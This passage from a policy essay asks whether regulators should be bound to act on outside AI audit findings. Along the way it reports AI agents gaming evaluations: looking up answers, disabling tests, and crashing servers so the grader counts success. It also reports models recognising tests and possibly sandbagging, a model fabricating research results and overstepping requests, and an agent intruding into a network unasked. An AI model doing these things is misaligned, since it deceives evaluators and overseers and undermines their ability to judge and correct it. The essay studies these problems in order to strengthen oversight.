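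The network works mainly on methods. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and in February 2026 published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated tests, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). They met again in Seoul in 2026. Members have also run joint tests, including one in 2025 of whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud.

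The agreed practices are voluntary. NIST noted that they reflect much of CAISI's work, including its January draft on automated tests. An outside evaluator who persuades one influential member to improve its methods could therefore affect how several governments test models.

NIST does not describe the network as a place to share findings about particular models. Members make separate agreements for closer cooperation. For example, AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with Australia's institute. In June it issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany, which is not a member in its own right.

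Sharing findings about individual models across the whole network would be awkward, because the EU's member, the AI Office, can fine the companies concerned. A developer that gave AISI confidential access might object if AISI passed the results straight to that office. AISI avoids this problem when it publishes a result, because anyone, including the AI Office, can then read it.

South Korea also has a binding law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the government. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law also provides for a national AI safety institute, so the Korean institute has a firmer legal basis than AISI.

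### The intrusion case in Britain

Suppose the evaluator in the intrusion case is British and takes the result to AISI. Staff there would understand it quickly, since they run similar tests. If the developer had an agreement with AISI, AISI could repeat the attack with the safeguards off and discuss it with the company. It could also publish its findings, which would put more pressure on the developer than a report from a little-known group. But the developer could leave the false claim in its safety report, and AISI would not have to tell the evaluator what it had done with the result.

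The Competition and Markets Authority could be more useful if the developer repeated the claim in its advertising. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. It would have to show that the claim was likely to affect what an average customer decided to buy. That would be difficult to show for a sentence in a technical report, but easier for a slogan on the subscription page.

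The evaluator could also send the result to a parliamentary committee as written evidence. By convention, the government normally replies to a committee's report within two months, so it should answer *Guardrails for growth* by about 18 January 2027. Ministers answer the committee's recommendations, not each piece of evidence, but if the MPs used the intrusion case to argue for a right of access to models, the government would be expected to respond to that argument in public.

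## Whether regulators should be bound to act on audit findings

Unlike a committee of MPs, an evaluator who shows that a model can break into a network has no claim to a reasoned reply, unless an authority happens to be proposing a rule on the subject. The case for requiring regulators to respond, or even to act, rests on four claims:

1. Outside evaluators find problems that developers miss or withhold.
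2. Publishing those findings does not reliably get the problems fixed.
3. A public authority can tell good findings from bad ones.
4. Authorities would make better decisions if they had to respond.

### Do outsiders find anything new?

AISI's simulations suggest that they do, because GPT-6 Astra did worse in them than OpenAI's own summary of its tests had implied.

Critics have also accused developers of withholding information. In an open letter, the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) and British politicians complained that Google DeepMind had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without being as open about testing as it had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google DeepMind said it had kept its commitments. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or left out bad results.

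Developers find many problems themselves. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users asked, though it rarely did so. R&D World pointed out that OpenAI had also admitted in its documentation that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR found the same cheating when it tested the model, so it had not uncovered anything OpenAI was hiding. Outside auditors can still be useful without being better than the developer's own staff, as long as they occasionally find something important.

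### Is publicity enough?

Without any legal order, OpenAI repaired the safeguards that AISI had broken in 2025, so pressure and good advice can work. But OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra despite AISI's results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) accepted that AI companies are able to correct themselves, but rated their voluntary commitments as "failing" on accountability because no forum required them to justify their safety decisions. Since that paper appeared in April, the AI Office has gained the power to demand explanations in Europe.

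Evaluators may also need permission to publish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR changed none of its conclusions, but it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Regulators cannot act on findings they never receive, so a duty to act would have to come with a right for evaluators to report to them.

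### Models that recognise tests

Officials can judge a finding only if the test behind it measures what it is supposed to. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, can undermine this. A model that detects a test might behave unusually well, behave badly because its actions seem to have no real consequences, or deliberately do poorly to hide an ability.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about where each record came from. Each record's score was the share of "test" answers. In a random pair of one test and one real conversation, the test had the higher score about 76% of the time for the weakest models and about 89% for the best, Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 50%. Each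 company's newer models did better than its older ones.

The study covered whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about being tested unprompted or change their behaviour. The choice of conversations can also change the ranking, because all the models tended to find those written by Claude models more lifelike. But OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

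*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that early versions of Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that Apollo Research doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator, probably Apollo, that declined to issue an assessment for this reason. A regulator legally required to act on assessments would have had no assessment to act on.

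### Agents that cheat

AI agents can also score highly on a test without the skill it is meant to measure. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past test records for such cases. Their paper, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, distinguishes "solution contamination", where the model finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked, from "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic marking without doing the task.

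| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of records solved by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searching the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | Looking up newer code in which someone had already fixed the bug | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switching off checks that the code had to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashing the server by other means | 4.8% |

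In one Cybench puzzle, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough and searched it for the format of the secret answer. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to put a server into an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the marking software counted this as a success.

CAISI had people confirm each successful case but warned that its search tool could have missed others. Failed attempts were much more common. For example, every model in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded.

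These rates are low, and a finding can still be useful when the model cheated. An attacker who wants to take a hospital's website offline would not care whether a model used the intended flaw or a flood of data. For a regulator, the CVE-Bench result would be poor evidence that GPT-4o can exploit the intended flaw, but reasonable evidence that it can crash a badly protected server.

Newer models cheat too. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to break the rules of its hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, there were five models, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of cases. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads the records by hand before it publishes a score, and believes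 that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Evaluators may not have time for this checking just before a release.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how cheating is counted. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it left those attempts out. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a law had required action above 100 hours, the same test could have supported either acting or not acting.

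### Weak statistics and limited access

An honestly reported score can still mislead if it comes from too few questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right, from generalized accuracy, the share it would get right among all similar questions. A regulator usually cares about generalized accuracy, because a real attack on a hospital, for example, would not use the exact tasks in a benchmark.

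The science benchmark GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 questions. If a model answers each once and gets 91% right, the standard error of its generalized accuracy is √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 198), or about 2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 95%. CAISI's scores of 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 therefore do not show which model knows more science, and a legal threshold of 91% would treat them differently for no good reason.

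NIST tried a more elaborate method, a generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 models. Like the method CAISI used to rank GLM-5.2, it accounts for how hard each question is. It often gives a narrower range, but it makes more assumptions, which evaluators have to check. Better statistics don't help if the benchmark is too unlike real work. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton comment on NIST's January draft, drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and found signs of a gap between test scores and how dependably agents work in practice. The comment describes these findings as preliminary.

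Limited access makes all these problems harder to detect. AISI could not study how GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reasoned about cheating because it did not have full access to their written reasoning. Even full access may not be enough. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers had to look inside a Claude Mythos model to discover that it recognised tests without writing this down. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, recommends standard access for independent evaluators, models whose reasoning people can read, and stronger safeguards after release. Stronger safeguards are sensible even if testing improves, since some dangerous models will probably still pass.

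### False alarms and missed dangers

Suppose a regulator receives test results for 1,000 models over several years, and 100 of the models are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly raises an alarm for 10% of the harmless ones. It therefore produces 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, and clears 20 dangerous models. The test is wrong about only 11% of models, but more than half of its alarms are false because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones.

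A regulator that trusted every alarm would delay 90 harmless products, some of which might help companies find flaws in their own software. A missed danger is harder to notice than a false alarm. Officials might stop investigating the model, and the developer could cite the result in its defence, as X did with its audit.

The regulator could ask a second evaluator to repeat the test on the 170 models that raised an alarm. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 64 of the dangerous models again and only 9 harmless ones, so about 88% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the number of missed dangerous models would rise from 20 to 36. The two tests may also make the same mistakes, since a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other.

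Nobody knows the true error rates for frontier models, which is a strong reason not to attach heavy penalties to a single score. This objection applies less to the intrusion case, because officials can check the evaluator's record of the attack and repeat it without knowing how often such tests are wrong.

### Would a duty improve decisions?

If officials have to explain why they refuse to act on a finding, they must at least read it, and others can then challenge their reasons. But even a thorough explanation can be wrong, and the FAA explained its decision on infants in airliners without changing it.

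A duty can also slow an authority down. American legal scholars have long complained that agencies avoid making rules because answering every significant comment takes so much work, though studies disagree on how often this happens. AI regulators have few staff and would receive many weak reports alongside the good ones. If 200 findings arrived in a year and a reasoned reply to each took three working days, the replies would occupy about three people. If every finding required a 60-day investigation, the work would occupy about 55 people, more than the AI Office's whole enforcement team of 38.

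Some critics doubt that a new authority would be competent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the House bill would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office". A duty to respond to audit findings might force Congress to provide more staff, or it might only create a backlog of unanswered findings.

### Keeping evaluators apart from regulators

Many evaluators would rather not have legal consequences attached to their work. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, credited the early institutes' speed partly to their lack of regulatory powers, which spared them paperwork and political fights. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich, who worked at the American institute, recalled that it grew out of voluntary access the White House had negotiated with company leaders.

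The main worry is that companies would stop being candid. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company and let it read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. A company's lawyers would probably advise against such openness if the material could be used in an enforcement case. METR argued that evaluators can try new methods more easily without "the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". *Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford paper on cooperation between AISI and the AI Office, recommended that the two bodies work separately where confidentiality requires it but share information on incidents.

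One reply is to make access compulsory, as the EU has done. A company that has to hand over its models can't punish a critical evaluator by refusing it access to the next one. Voluntary access also fails in other ways. Araujo and colleagues cite 2024 press reports that some companies had not given AISI the access they had promised, although AISI denied this. In its inquiry into the escaped agents, the AI Office also had to move from asking for documents voluntarily to making formal requests.

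However, the law is better at compelling developers to share models and documents than to give advice. It can require a developer to hand over its test records, but it is much harder to make an engineer mention which result worries her most.

In US aviation, pilots and others can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which collects the reports for the FAA, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The EU's aviation reporting law, Regulation 376/2014, provides for both compulsory and voluntary reports, removes names, and protects people who make honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) takes this as evidence that regulators can require reports without punishing the people who make them, and suggests a similar approach for serious incidents under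 the AI Act.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Thousands of pilots report to NASA, so removing a name hides the pilot's identity fairly well. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and anyone in the industry could probably guess which one had reported an unusual failure. Aviation reporting also mainly protects individuals, whereas an AI company with immunity might report a problem to avoid a penalty and then keep selling the model. A better rule would protect the report but let officials penalise a company that leaves the problem unfixed.

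It is also unclear how much enforcement would reduce candour. Most leading Western developers signed the EU's Code of Practice knowing that their evaluators' reports would go to a regulator. The case for keeping evaluators and regulators in separate organisations is stronger than the case for keeping findings from regulators altogether. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose separate funding for the people who write safety standards, build the testing tools and run the evaluations. They also propose that companies commit to several years of money and model access in one agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

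### Three ways to bind a regulator

A law could require an authority to give reasons, to investigate serious findings, or to hold back a model that fails a test.

| | Give reasons | Investigate above a threshold | Automatic delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority must do | Reply by a deadline and explain its decision | Repeat the test or demand the developer's records | Keep the model off the market until it passes |
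| What it can still decide | Whether to act at all | Whether to act on what it finds | Very little |
| Cost of a false alarm | A few days of staff time | Weeks or months of staff time | A late release for a harmless model |
| Effect of a missed danger | No finding to answer | No investigation | A dangerous model goes on sale with an official pass |

**A duty to give reasons** is the least demanding option for everyone. It would apply to outside findings the kind of duty that the Secretary of Transportation already owes the NTSB. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessors left final decisions with government agencies, and Nguyen and colleagues would label early evaluations as provisional. Both proposals are more compatible with a duty to reply to outsiders than with an automatic penalty, though neither includes such a duty. Opponents of frontier regulation also have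 less reason to object, because the duty falls on the government, not companies. In the intrusion case, the evaluator would at least learn whether anyone had repeated the attack.

A duty to investigate depends on where the law sets the threshold. Among the American bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating one. According to PolicyRisk, it would require large developers to have annual independent audits, and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical incidents would determine when the Secretary of Commerce can act. Officials could still decide not to act, so Congress would have to turn that power into a duty. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is much like the one in California's SB 53, including the figure of 50 deaths. OpenAI partly supports the bill, which is sponsored by Obernolte and Trahan. It endorsed the audit requirement in September, the first time it had backed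 such a federal mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

A threshold based on evidence would work better than one based on deaths, which would exclude the intrusion case because nobody was harmed. For example, the authority might have to investigate when two unconnected evaluators reproduce a result that contradicts a developer's published safety claim. This would filter out most weak reports before officials spent months on them, but it would also delay action on a finding that only one team had the skill or access to produce.

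In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI proposed in 2025 that AISI become a regulator with power to enforce safety standards. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argued in August 2026 that regulation is necessary because AISI's job is only to understand dangerous abilities and advise ministers. Ritchie's argument does not require AISI to be the regulator, and a separate one would do less damage to AISI's relations with companies.

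Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supports **automatic consequences**. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he proposed that companies voluntarily give a new standards body up to 30 days to review each model before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

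Members of Congress have considered similar powers, though officials would decide when to use them. Stan reported that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court under the September Senate draft. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

President Trump's order of June 2026 rules out using its testing system as a compulsory licence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt more broadly that controlling models is the best way to prevent harm. They want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, such as email filters that catch fraud, because a model often cannot distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones. Their argument is persuasive for an email, which looks the same whoever asks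 for it, but less so for an agent that breaks into a network without being asked to, because the developer may be the only one able to prevent the attack.

Nguyen and colleagues object to certifying a model from one set of tests when both models and tests change so quickly. Hassabis's plan partly answers this by waiting until the tests work, but it would still treat a pass as permission to release. A pass means only that the evaluators found nothing, which can happen because the model recognised the tests. A demonstrated attack is much better evidence than a pass. A legislature that wanted audit findings to have some automatic effect could therefore start by requiring a short pause after a reproduced attack, with a quick appeal to a court, and giving no legal protection to a model that passes.
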